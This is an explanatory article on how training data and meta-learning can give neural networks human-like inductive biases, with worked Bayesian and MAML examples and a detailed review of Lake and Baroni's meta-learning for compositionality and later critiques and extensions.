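# Instilling human inductive biases through training data and meta-learning

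## What inductive biases are and how training can supply them

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. People bring strong inductive biases to nearly everything they learn. Babies, for instance, seem disposed from the start to track objects and infer causes. Artificial neural networks, which underlie most current AI, also have inductive biases, but often different ones, so a network and a person can draw different conclusions from the same examples. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science have tried to narrow this gap in two ways. Some build human-like assumptions into the network's design. Others take an ordinary network and change what it learns from, either by choosing its training data or by meta-learning, which means training it on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

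The gap is clearest in the amount of data each kind of learner needs. Large language models train on trillions of words, while a human learner needs 10 million to 100 million by current estimates. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on the human amount have much less impressive abilities, and takes this as evidence that they lack human-like biases. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains why people would have such biases. A lifetime supplies well under a million hours of experience, and people cannot copy what is in another person's brain. Since their data are fixed, they can learn more from them only by having good biases. An engineer can usually collect more data instead, except where data are scarce or a machine must adapt quickly to a particular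 person.

### Why data never settle a generalization

Any finite set of observations fits more than one rule. David Hume raised this in 1748 as the problem of inferring the unobserved from the observed. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that in 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than consistency with the training examples, and proved that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorize. No single bias suits every problem. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarizes the no-free-lunch theorem as implying that every learning algorithm generalizes better on some distributions of data and worse on others.

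Griffiths and Lake's group give a small example in which someone learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to name another valid string. Both "3,4 -> 5" and "3,4 -> 3" are consistent with what the learner has seen. A learner who has the number line in mind might give the first answer, while one who expects valid strings to share characters with the original might give the second.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know what each name and predicate means and how to join them. Another might have memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. The two agree on every sentence until somebody introduces a new name, z, in the sentence Fz. Only the first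 speaker can then understand Gz and Hz, which combine z with other predicates.

### A worked example

Probability theory can quantify a bias. Suppose a learner sees three strings from an unknown language, a, aa and aaa, and weighs two hypotheses. Under the first, the language allows any number of a's, and the speaker flips a fair coin after each a to decide whether to stop. String lengths then follow a geometric distribution with p = 1/2, so lengths one, two and three have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Under the second, the language allows one to three a's, with each length equally likely.

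The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. This is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 for the first hypothesis and 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 for the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 64 to 27, or about 2.4 to 1, in favour of the second hypothesis, because it gives no probability to longer strings, none of which appeared in the data.

That is not yet a conclusion. The learner also needs a prior, which is an inductive bias written as a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data are seen. One common choice rewards brevity: each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. If "any number of a's" takes four bits fewer to write down than "one to three a's", it starts with an advantage of 2⁴ = 16 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

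$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{1/64}{1/27} \times 16 = 6.75$$

The first hypothesis now leads by 6.75 to 1, even though the data favored the second. The prior also affects predictions. The next string has a 1/8 probability of being longer than aaa under the first hypothesis and zero probability under the second. A learner who began with equal priors should therefore put the chance of a longer string at about 4 percent, while the learner who prefers short descriptions should put it at about 11 percent.

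Data can still overturn the prior. A single aaaa eliminates the second hypothesis. Evidence for the second hypothesis builds up slowly: if the learner sees a, aa and aaa four times each and nothing longer, the likelihood ratio grows to about 32 to 1 in its favor, making it roughly twice as probable as the first. Which learner did better over those twelve strings depends on the true language, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the same point about inductive biases in general.

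The four-bit difference depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses. In a notation with a ready-made symbol for "one to three", the second hypothesis could easily be the shorter one. A preference for simplicity therefore does not settle what counts as simple, and a human-like learner would also have to judge simplicity as humans do.

### Where a bias can sit

A neural network has an architecture, the fixed structure of units, connections and update rules, and weights, the numbers on the connections that training adjusts. Its preferences come from this whole arrangement rather than from an explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) names four components that together determine these preferences: architecture, training data, loss function and optimization. Initial weights should be listed separately because one kind of meta-learning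 works only through them.

- Architecture: a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so that a shifted object produces a shifted response. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) treats this as the standard example of a bias that comes with the design.
- Initial weights: training usually starts from random numbers, but it can start from weights that already lie close to useful solutions, and the starting point affects which solution a short course of training reaches.
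- Training data: a network that can label its training images by texture alone may never learn to use shape. *Shortcut Learning* warns that more data of the same sort rarely removes such shortcuts, whereas data that researchers have altered to block a particular shortcut can.
- Objective: the loss function, which measures the network's error, decides which mistakes are costly and so steers the search among possible solutions.
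- Optimizer: this is the update rule that changes the weights. It belongs to the architecture in the wide sense, but engineers can swap it separately. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice, pushes networks toward simple functions.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points out that many of these biases get into a system without anyone choosing them. In its example of how persistent biases can be, a model that can only draw straight lines will misfit the curve y = x² however many points it is trained on.

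Small changes to a model's architecture can substantially affect how well it learns. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models after replacing the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's summed input into its output. They first let the curves adapt to one dataset, then froze them and trained fresh models, carrying over only 128 numbers. Curves tuned to a dataset improved learning on that dataset in all seven cases, but curves tuned to school mathematics did worse than the standard design on ordinary prose and code. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and whether larger ones would benefit in the same way remains open. The experiment also blurs the line between architecture and training, because the helpful curves were themselves learned from data.

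In the textbook definition that Griffiths cites, inductive bias is anything *other than* the data that influences a learner's conclusion. Data can still supply a bias when there are two rounds of learning, because whatever a network learns in the first round is part of what it brings to the second. Griffiths and colleagues accordingly hold that a pretrained network can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from a network of the same kind that starts from scratch. A claim that training gave a network a bias is therefore clearer if it specifies which later data the bias is meant to act on.

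### Two kinds of meta-learning

Meta-learning arranges those two rounds deliberately. The network trains on a long series of episodes, each a small task with its own study examples, which come with answers, and its own queries for the network to answer. Learning within one episode is the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts the network more slowly, across episodes, so that the inner loop works better.

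Griffiths and his co-authors illustrate how the choice of episodes determines the bias. In each episode, the network sees a few images labelled as members or non-members of a new category, and the labels fit both a category of shape and a category of colour. The queries are images that belong to one of these categories but not the other. If the correct answers always follow shape, a network that masters the series should learn to expect new categories to depend on shape. Flipping the query labels should lead the same network, given the same study images, to expect colour instead.

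In the first of the two main forms, memory-based meta-learning, the study examples are part of the input. With θ for the weights and $D_k$ for the study examples of episode k, the function that the network applies to a query x in that episode is

$$f_k(x) = f_\theta(x, D_k)$$

The network uses the same weights in every episode, and its answer changes with the examples that precede the query. During training, the outer loop adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the query error summed over episodes. The network's memory starts empty in each episode, so information carries over only through the weights. At test time the weights are frozen, so the network learns from new study examples only through its activations, the temporary values its units take as it processes the input. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call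 in-context learning. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used the memory-based form to train a network to combine invented words.

This form is closely linked to priors. A Bayesian learner facing an unknown task would start from the probability of each task, update it on the examples so far, and average the predictions of all tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that a meta-trained network makes nearly the same predictions if it is flexible enough to represent them and training converges fully. The prior is then the frequency with which each task occurs among the training episodes, so the designer doesn't have to write it into the network. In the example of the a's, a designer who sampled "any number of a's" sixteen times as often as "one to three a's" should get a network that, after seeing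 a, aa and aaa, gives a longer string a probability of about 11 percent. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) says that such systems behave *as if* they had a probabilistic model, which is a claim about their outputs and not their inner workings. The guarantee also covers only new episodes from the same source as the training episodes, which excludes any kind of episode that never occurred in training.

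The second form is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Here the network does change its weights for each episode, by ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop tunes the weights from which it starts:

$$\theta_k' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_k^{\text{study}}(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_k L_k^{\text{query}}(\theta_k')$$

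The left-hand formula is the inner loop. It starts from the shared weights θ and takes a step of size α in the direction that most quickly reduces the error L on the study examples of episode k. The right-hand formula is the outer loop, which adjusts θ to minimize the query error across episodes, measured *after* that step.

A network with a single weight shows what this changes. Suppose one task has the error θ² and another has the error 4(θ − 1)², with α = 0.1, and for simplicity the study and query errors coincide. Ordinary training on both tasks together settles at θ = 0.8, where the summed error is 0.8, and one gradient step for each task reduces it to about 0.42. MAML minimizes only the error after that step, and it settles at θ = 0.2. The summed error there is 2.6 before adaptation, more than three times as high, but about 0.13 after one step for each task. The second task has a steep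 error curve, so a single step removes most of its error. The starting weight can therefore lie closer to the answer to the first task, where steps are small.

The outer loop must compute how a change in the starting weights alters the result of a gradient step. This requires taking a gradient through a gradient, which takes extra computation. But the method works with any network that learns by gradient descent, adds no parameters, and lets the learner take more steps if more data arrive. Finn and her co-authors reported that it beat the recurrent memory networks of the time at classifying images from a few examples. The two forms are not sharply distinct, though. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a memory-based network that could carry out gradient-based learning within its activations.

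Good starting weights act much like a prior, since they make some solutions quick to reach and others slow. Griffiths writes that the correspondence with Bayesian inference can be made exact for at least one popular approach, though others dispute that MAML learns a prior in any full sense. He also compares the outer loop of meta-learning to evolution and the inner loop to individual learning. Over many generations, evolution tuned the biases that each person brings to learning within one short lifetime. If evolution produced human biases this way, an artificial outer loop might produce them in a machine.

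### The question about human values

Value learning means inferring what people value from their judgments or behaviour, so that a machine can act on it in new situations. As with the strings of a's, the evidence is too limited to settle on one answer. A man who returns a lost wallet and then a lost phone may believe that people should get their property back, or he may return things only when the owner could trace him. Both explanations fit his record. Other people will mostly guess similar motives because they share biases about one another. A machine with different biases could fit the same record perfectly and still do something no one wanted in an unfamiliar situation.

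One answer is that the machine must share the structure of the human brain, a condition that may be called architectural match. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives a version of this answer. It suggests that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as templates, which worked because their brains were alike. They came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe, and much of human sympathy grew from this. An AI has no such template and must learn a model of human beings from scratch, as something unlike itself. On this view, a human upbringing would not make up the difference, because culture shaped human values only through its detailed interaction with the human brain.

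*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) makes a milder proposal called "anthropomorphic design", which means building AI systems that share structural features with the human mind. A system that starts with a more accurate picture of how human goals are organized may need fewer examples to learn particular goals. This supports giving a system a good prior, but does not by itself settle whether the prior has to come from the architecture.

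The rival answer is that the right training can substitute for the structure. In language and concept learning, Griffiths and Lake's group already hold that meta-learning lets networks generalize in more sophisticated ways without changes to today's architectures. The essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* discusses the wider question of whether training data determine what an AI becomes, including its values. Extending the claim from grammar to values requires separate evidence.

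In this dispute, "the structure of the brain" can mean the brain's learning circuitry or its innate drives. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. (Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents his work to a general audience.) His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) places the cortex and striatum, among other regions, in the learning subsystem, which runs learning algorithms that start from random settings. The steering subsystem holds logic that the genes specify, including innate social drives that underlie compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice. A machine could match the human brain in its learning circuitry, its innate drives, both or neither.

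The two kinds of match correspond to different places where a bias can sit. Learning circuitry consists of architecture and update rules. Innate drives work more like an objective, because they determine which outcomes count as good or bad for the learner. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly distinguishes the brain's architecture from its loss functions, and adds that loss functions can be carried over to artificial systems directly, though aligning a machine with human values need not mean copying human loss functions exactly. A cortex-like learner with no social drives would match humans in circuitry but not in drives. An ordinary transformer, the network design behind current language models, could in principle match them only in drives, if its reward function were modelled on human ones. Meta-learning on well-chosen episodes is most directly relevant to the first kind of match, because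 it changes how a network generalizes from examples. A network that has learned to predict compassionate judgments from a few cases has acquired a human-like bias about compassion, but it may still have nothing that functions as a compassionate drive.

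## Training a transformer to combine words as people do

The best-known attempt to give an ordinary network a human bias through meta-learning concerns how people combine words. Someone who learns the verb "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice". This ability to understand new combinations of known parts by applying the same rules to them is called systematic generalization. For decades, a prominent argument was that neural networks could not do this unless their structure already contained something like rules and symbols. Word combination is therefore a good test of whether training can substitute for built-in structure.

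### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the argument in 1988. They started from two features of human thought, systematicity and productivity. Thought is systematic in that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". It is productive in that people can understand and produce an unlimited number of new sentences from a finite vocabulary. Both features follow naturally if the mind represents a sentence as a structure of parts and applies rules to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network's ability to understand one of the John and Mary sentences is separate from its ability to understand the other, and that nothing in the network's design guarantees it will have both.

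Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma. Either networks fail to reproduce this behaviour, or they succeed only by implementing a system of symbols and rules, in which case they explain nothing new about the mind. Experiments can test whether networks fail, but judging whether a successful network merely implements a symbol system requires knowing what happens inside it and deciding what counts as a symbol system. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument rests on features all networks share, so it would imply that even a network running a symbolic system could not be systematic. Yet everyone in the debate agrees that a network can run such a system.

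Early tests of modern networks seemed to favour Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "walk left", each paired with the actions that carry it out. In one version, the training data contained "jump" only as a one-word command, while the other verbs also appeared in longer commands. The networks were almost perfect when the researchers split the commands at random between training and testing, but they got only about 1.2 percent of the longer commands with "jump" right.

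Other researchers responded by changing the architecture. Russin and colleagues describe a network that processes sentence structure and word content in separate streams, which scored 78.4 percent on this test, and a similar design that scored 98.8 percent. A hybrid system that inferred explicit symbolic rules scored close to 100 percent. But these architectures have been hard to scale up to tasks such as language modelling, where large transformers with few built-in assumptions dominate.

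### One task with invented words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard architecture and changed the training instead. They call their method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. It is a memory-based form of meta-learning in which every episode has its own miniature language. To compare the network with people, they gave both the same test episode, with seven invented words and 14 study examples. Each example pairs a string of words with a row of coloured circles:

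| Words | Meaning | Study examples |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | Each names one colour | dax → RED; wif → GREEN; lug → BLUE; zup → YELLOW |
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE; dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | Puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | lug blicket wif → BLUE GREEN BLUE; wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | Swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it | lug kiki wif → GREEN BLUE; dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |
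| Combinations | kiki applies last | lug fep kiki wif → GREEN BLUE BLUE BLUE; lug kiki wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE; wif kiki dax blicket lug → RED BLUE RED GREEN; wif blicket dax kiki lug → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

The middle column is for the reader, as learners saw only the examples. Lake and Baroni assigned the words and colours at random for each participant.

One of the ten queries is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". Since kiki applies last, it divides the string into "zup blicket wif", which gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW, and "dax fep", which gives RED RED RED. Kiki then swaps the two parts, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. This answer has six circles, while no study example has more than four. All ten queries contain zup, which appears only by itself in the study examples. Zup has the same role as "jump" in SCAN, or the new name z in Evans's toy language.

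Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The remaining 25 learned the functions one at a time before seeing them combined, and the study examples stayed on the screen so that memory would not limit performance. Their answers followed the rules exactly 80.7 percent of the time. Someone who knew that an answer had two circles and guessed at random would be right 2.8 percent of the time. On answers longer than any in the study examples, people were right 72.5 percent of the time. These figures exclude 13 percent of the 25 people's answers, which came from people who failed to reproduce the relevant study examples in three attempts.

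In 24.4 percent of their errors, people translated one-to-one, giving every word exactly one circle, as if "zup fep" meant yellow and then some other colour. They also tended to keep the circles in the order of the words, for example answering "zup kiki dax" with YELLOW RED instead of RED YELLOW. Lake and Baroni call this iconic concatenation. Errors of this kind made up 23.3 percent of those that involved kiki.

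To observe these preferences more directly, Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the outputs for seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without any study examples. Any answer was acceptable, but most people followed the same preferences. Eighteen people (62.1 percent) translated one-to-one, and 23 (79.3 percent) kept the order of the words. Twenty-seven (93.1 percent) gave every instruction its own response, following a third preference called mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. Seventeen people followed all three.

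### How the network learned

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no components specifically for handling symbols or rules. Its three-layer encoder processed the query together with all the study examples, and its three-layer decoder produced the answer one circle at a time.

Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on 100,000 episodes. For each episode, a program generated a new grammar. It paired four words with four colours and chose three more words as functions. It then decided at random how many arguments each function took, whether an argument could be a whole string or only a single colour word, and how the function would repeat and rearrange its arguments. From each grammar, the program generated up to 14 study examples and 10 queries. The network never saw the grammar. A word that meant red in one episode could be a function that repeated its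 argument three times in the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from the study examples.

In each episode, the network also had to repeat the answers to the study examples, and Lake and Baroni report that this easy copying task was important for successful training. They excluded the grammar used in the human test from training, including versions of it with different words or colours.

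The network copied its human-like errors from training targets that Lake and Baroni had modelled on people's mistakes, rather than developing these biases for itself while learning to combine words. For 80 percent of the queries, the target was the answer that followed the rules. For the other 20 percent, a program substituted a human-like mistake. Lake and Baroni chose this proportion to match people's measured accuracy of 80.7 percent. The program chose with equal probability between a one-to-one translation and a noisy application of the rules. In the noisy version, each function with two arguments had a 50 percent chance of having its arguments mixed up, so that kiki, for example, might leave its neighbours in their original order.

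### How closely the network matched people

The best of ten training runs got every query right when it gave its single most probable answer. The average run scored 92.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and Lake and Baroni note that not every run trained successfully. To compare the network with people, they sampled answers from the best run according to the probabilities it assigned. These samples followed the rules 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for people. On longer answers, the rates were 77.8 percent for the network and 72.5 percent for people. Queries that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries.

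The kinds of error matched less well. One-to-one translations made up 56.3 percent of the network's errors but only 24.4 percent of people's. The training recipe explains the difference. To approximate human error, it applied a coin flip to 20 percent of the targets, which made 10 percent of all targets one-to-one translations. The network matched that rate almost exactly. Its error rate was 17.6 percent, and 56.3 percent of that is 9.9 percent of all its responses. People gave one-to-one translations in error in only about 4.7 percent of their responses, so the rate in the training data was too high.

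Lake and Baroni also measured how well several models predicted people's responses. They used the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the human responses together. Values closer to zero are better, and each one-point increase multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

| Model | Task with study examples | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of symbols | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
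| Transformer, meta-trained only to copy study examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Symbolic rules with random lapses | −538.8 | not tested |
| MLC with rule-following targets only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC with human-like targets | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| Symbolic rules with human biases added | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

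The transformers in this table share essentially the same architecture, so the large differences between them come from training. A network trained only on copying was poor at predicting people's responses. With ordinary training on the 14 study examples, none of ten runs got a single query right, even though Lake and Baroni stopped each run at the point where it did best on the test. Training on rule-following episodes produced most of the improvement in fit, and adding human-like errors to the targets improved it by another 139 points.

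The table also shows a limit to what the network adds. On the task with study examples, a hand-written set of symbolic rules did just as well once Lake and Baroni gave it the same biases. They consider this natural, since both models had the same biases to work with. The network's advantage appeared on the open-ended task, where they trained it on the responses of 23 or 24 people and asked it to predict the rest. Since people kept their seven answers consistent with one another, the network had to do so too. It answered the instructions one at a time and treated its earlier answers as study examples:

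$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_7 \mid x_1,\ldots,x_7)=\prod_{i=1}^{7} P(y_i \mid x_i, x_{<i}, y_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ is the response to it, and $x_{<i}$ and $y_{<i}$ are the earlier instructions and responses. In 65.0 percent of samples, the network gave the most common human response pattern, which follows all three biases. It translated one-to-one in 66.0 percent of samples, kept the order of the words in 85.0 percent and gave every instruction a different response in 99.0 percent, all within about six points of the human rates. It also captured some responses that only partly followed the biases, which the hand-written model could not learn.

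The network learned to apply rules systematically by practicing on many different grammars, and it picked up human preferences from targets that imitated human responses or were taken directly from them. To copy a human bias with this method, researchers have to measure it first. They can then write it into the targets or collect enough human responses for a network to learn from, as later work on records of human choices does.

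### New words and new sentence structures

Lake and Baroni next tried the method on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. These tests contain no human errors to imitate, so they measure only systematicity. Lake and Baroni reused each benchmark's own training sentences instead of inventing new grammars, and shuffled the meanings of some words from episode to episode. In one SCAN episode, "jump" might mean walking and "look" might mean turning left, while words such as "twice" and "around" kept their usual meanings. The network had to learn the shuffled meanings from ten study examples. At test time the words had their original meanings, and for the "jump" test one of the study examples was the one-word command "jump".

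The same kind of transformer got 99.27 percent of the longer "jump" commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22 percent wrong with MLC. On two other SCAN tests, the error rate fell from 51.13 to 0.04 percent for new combinations with "around right" and from 100 to 0.06 percent for new combinations with "opposite right". On the 18 types of COGS question that concern new words and new uses of words, it fell from 6.08 to 0.87 percent.

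MLC got every item wrong on other parts of the same benchmarks, namely the SCAN test that required longer outputs than in training and the three types of COGS question with new and more complex sentence structures. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the training had supplied systematicity but not productivity. Shuffling the words gives a network plenty of practice with unfamiliar meanings but none with unfamiliar structures.

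This is compatible with the network's results on the invented-word task, where it often gave correct answers longer than any in the study examples, because the training episodes for that task included answers of up to eight circles. An answer of six circles was longer than any the network had seen in that episode but within the range it had practised across episodes. Lake and Baroni likewise say that a query may be out-of-distribution with respect to the study examples, so long as the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes. If the episode itself is of a new kind, meta-learning alone will not get a standard network to generalize to it.

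It is harder to say how close the resemblance has to be. Lake and Baroni built 130 new episodes around 26 function rules that had never occurred in training. The best networks learned and applied these rules with over 99 percent accuracy, so they had not simply memorized a list of functions. Still, the new rules came from the same generator as the training rules. They rearranged and repeated their arguments in a new way, which is a much smaller step than a new kind of sentence.

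The same limit applies to the human biases. In a supplementary experiment, Lake and Baroni gave 22 people 14 short trials, most of which tested the biases under different circumstances. In some, the study examples contradicted mutual exclusivity by showing two words with the same meaning. In others, the number of available colours changed. People followed mutual exclusivity in 68.2 percent of their responses overall, and less often when they had seen counterexamples or when more colours were available. The network trained for both earlier tasks followed it in 98.0 percent of samples, whatever the circumstances. One likely reason is that the grammars in its training episodes never gave two colour words the same colour. The network kept to the order of words less often than people did, in 66.7 percent of responses compared with 93.9 percent.

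The comparison put the network at a disadvantage because it could not take the number of available colours into account, except by ruling out the missing ones. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on the 22 people's responses, it closely reproduced the human rates, at 68.6 percent for mutual exclusivity and 93.8 percent for word order, but it had already seen those responses in training. The experiment shows that a network can learn when people relax a bias, but may apply the bias too rigidly if its training never included such cases. An average over familiar cases would not reveal this, because rigid and flexible versions of the bias give the same answers there.

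### Whether the network is really systematic

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that Lake and Baroni have not met the 1988 challenge. They compared Lake and Baroni's 200 validation episodes with the 100,000 training episodes, ignoring which words and colours each one used. In 179 of the 200, the combination of three functions had already appeared in training. A network could have memorized such combinations and used the study examples only to find out which word had which role.

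This objection seriously weakens the average validation score of 95.3 percent as evidence that the network generalizes to new grammars. It is weaker against the test that people took, because Lake and Baroni had removed the test's grammar from training, including any version with the words and colours relabelled. The network also cannot have memorized the 26 new rules, and at most could have drawn on similar ones.

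Woydt and colleagues also tested one of Lake and Baroni's trained networks ten times on each validation query. It got only 41 percent right in the worst episode, and 52 and 54 percent in the next two worst. In the worst episode, the network kept confusing the words for "twice" and "thrice". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice". Woydt and colleagues expect that a person would at least suspect that two different words differ in meaning, which is the mutual exclusivity that nearly everyone showed in the open-ended task. In another episode, for which they wrote their own queries, the network grouped the words in a consistent but unintended way, then did not follow that grouping on a query with a similar structure.

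These are the worst of 200 episodes, so 41 percent accuracy does not represent typical performance. The choice of network may also have lowered accuracy. Its file name contains "BIML", which appears to stand for the "behaviourally informed" meta-learning that put human-like errors into the targets. If the ten answers to each query were random samples, this training should have made somewhat under a fifth of them break the rules, which is too few to account for the 59 percent error rate. The errors put into the targets also did not include confusing "twice" with "thrice".

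It is less clear that the failures differ from human ones, because Woydt and colleagues report no human data on these episodes. They propose that a successful meta-learning system should consistently avoid non-systematic errors, which do not follow from any stable assumption. Lake and Baroni's participants might not meet that standard either. They got almost a fifth of their answers wrong, and the two biases Lake and Baroni identified explain only part of those mistakes. A network can therefore fall short of ideal systematicity and still be about as systematic as a person.

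The disagreement is also about what would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, so Woydt and colleagues hold that one systematic network would not refute them, but a training method that *reliably* produced such networks would. By that standard, the variation between Lake and Baroni's runs matters more than the best run's perfect score. Woydt and colleagues recommend networks that repeatedly check their inferred rules against the study examples and correct them, and they believe this requires symbolic representations inside the network. They also cite a 2023 reply to Lake and Baroni in which Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas reported non-systematic behaviour.

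The second half of the 1988 dilemma, that a successful network might merely implement a symbolic system, matters less to anyone who mainly wants a machine to generalize as people do. Such a network would still have learned that system through training, with no change to its architecture. Reliability matters a great deal, though, because occasional inexplicable errors are a problem whatever mechanism produces them.

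### Whether people learned to combine words in the same way

The main limit of Lake and Baroni's network is that new episodes must resemble the ones it was trained on. Russin and colleagues suggest that people may share this limit. They hypothesize that human compositionality is itself a product of meta-learning, in which case people would generalize to new combinations only in domains for which evolution or earlier experience had prepared them.

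If the hypothesis is right, children should get better at combining rules as they gain experience. Russin and colleagues cite evidence that they do, and that children also become more efficient at learning new things. They add that people often fail to generalize beyond what they practiced in some motor tasks, and learn new categories more easily when these fit familiar features. As further evidence, both language models and meta-trained networks combined elements much better when they could learn from examples in their input than when they had to rely on what training had stored in their weights. The interaction between the two kinds of learning also reproduced the effect of training order on people in an earlier experiment.

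This evidence is indirect, because memory, attention and reasoning also improve as children grow up, and any of them could make children better at combining rules. Russin and colleagues concede that it is difficult to establish whether a task is new relative to a lifetime of experience, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any successful generalization might rest on forgotten practice. Lake and Baroni are more cautious about development, saying that training on a long series of related grammars is not a plausible account of childhood, and that their network models the skills of adults but not how adults acquired them.

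The hypothesis still leaves a role for the brain's structure. Russin and colleagues point out that the brain partly separates information about structure from information about content. In vision, for example, one pathway mainly represents where things are and another what they are. This separation could help a compositional way of learning emerge from much less data than a transformer needs. If so, a machine without the brain's structure could partly make up for its absence with more or better-chosen practice.

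### From invented words to shapes

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method also works outside language in *Compositional-ARC*. Their puzzles are inspired by the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Each of their grids is ten by ten and contains one or two objects. An object may move, rotate, flip, grow or change colour, depending on its shape, its colour and whether a particular second object is present.

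In one episode, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects that share the grid with the second object grow to the left. The 12 study examples show each cue alone twice and each pair of cues twice. The query shows an object with all three cues, and the network has to draw the grid after all three changes. The effects of the cues vary between episodes, as the meanings of the invented words did.

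Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on 82,908 episodes and tested it on 8,546 others. The training episodes included the individual changes but not the triple combinations used in the test. The network drew the entire grid correctly for 78.26 percent of the test queries. Its accuracy averaged 86.73 percent across this and three other splits of the data into training and test sets. On a harder version with more directions and colours, its accuracy was 88.10 percent.

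They also removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. Without the copying task, average accuracy fell from 86.73 to 69.05 percent, which supports Lake and Baroni's view that copying is important. Without study examples of single cues, it fell to 75.27 percent. Without examples of pairs, it fell to 21.01 percent and varied widely between splits of the data. So the network was good at going from two changes to three, but much worse at combining three changes it had only seen one at a time. The failures of Lake and Baroni's model on longer outputs and new structures suggest a similar dependence on small steps.

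This experiment tests only systematicity. Mondorf and colleagues left human-like errors out of the targets and did not compare the network with people, so the result extends the method to spatial reasoning but does not show that the network's biases there are human.

General-purpose language models did badly on the same test. GPT-4o got 0.99 percent of the grids right, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 2.66 percent, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got 0.53 percent on its low setting. When the examples showed the triple combination directly, o3-mini got 64.04 percent right, so much of its difficulty lay in combining the changes. A specialized language model with 8 billion parameters, from the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize, scored 0.70 percent at first and 78.20 percent after further training on the study examples of the test episodes. The second score was about the same as the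 small network's on that division of the data. The small network had practised on tens of thousands of similar episodes and the general-purpose models had no such preparation, so the comparison is evidence that targeted practice helps but doesn't show that small networks are better than large ones.

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have replaced them, so their scores do not describe current systems. The same caution applies to Lake and Baroni's 2023 trial of GPT-4. The model got 58 percent of the invented-word queries right when the examples were sorted by length, and 14 percent when they were in random order. Presentation can matter just as much on SCAN, where Russin and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7 percent on a compositional test with an ordinary prompt, and 99.7 percent with a prompt that broke the problem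 into easier steps.

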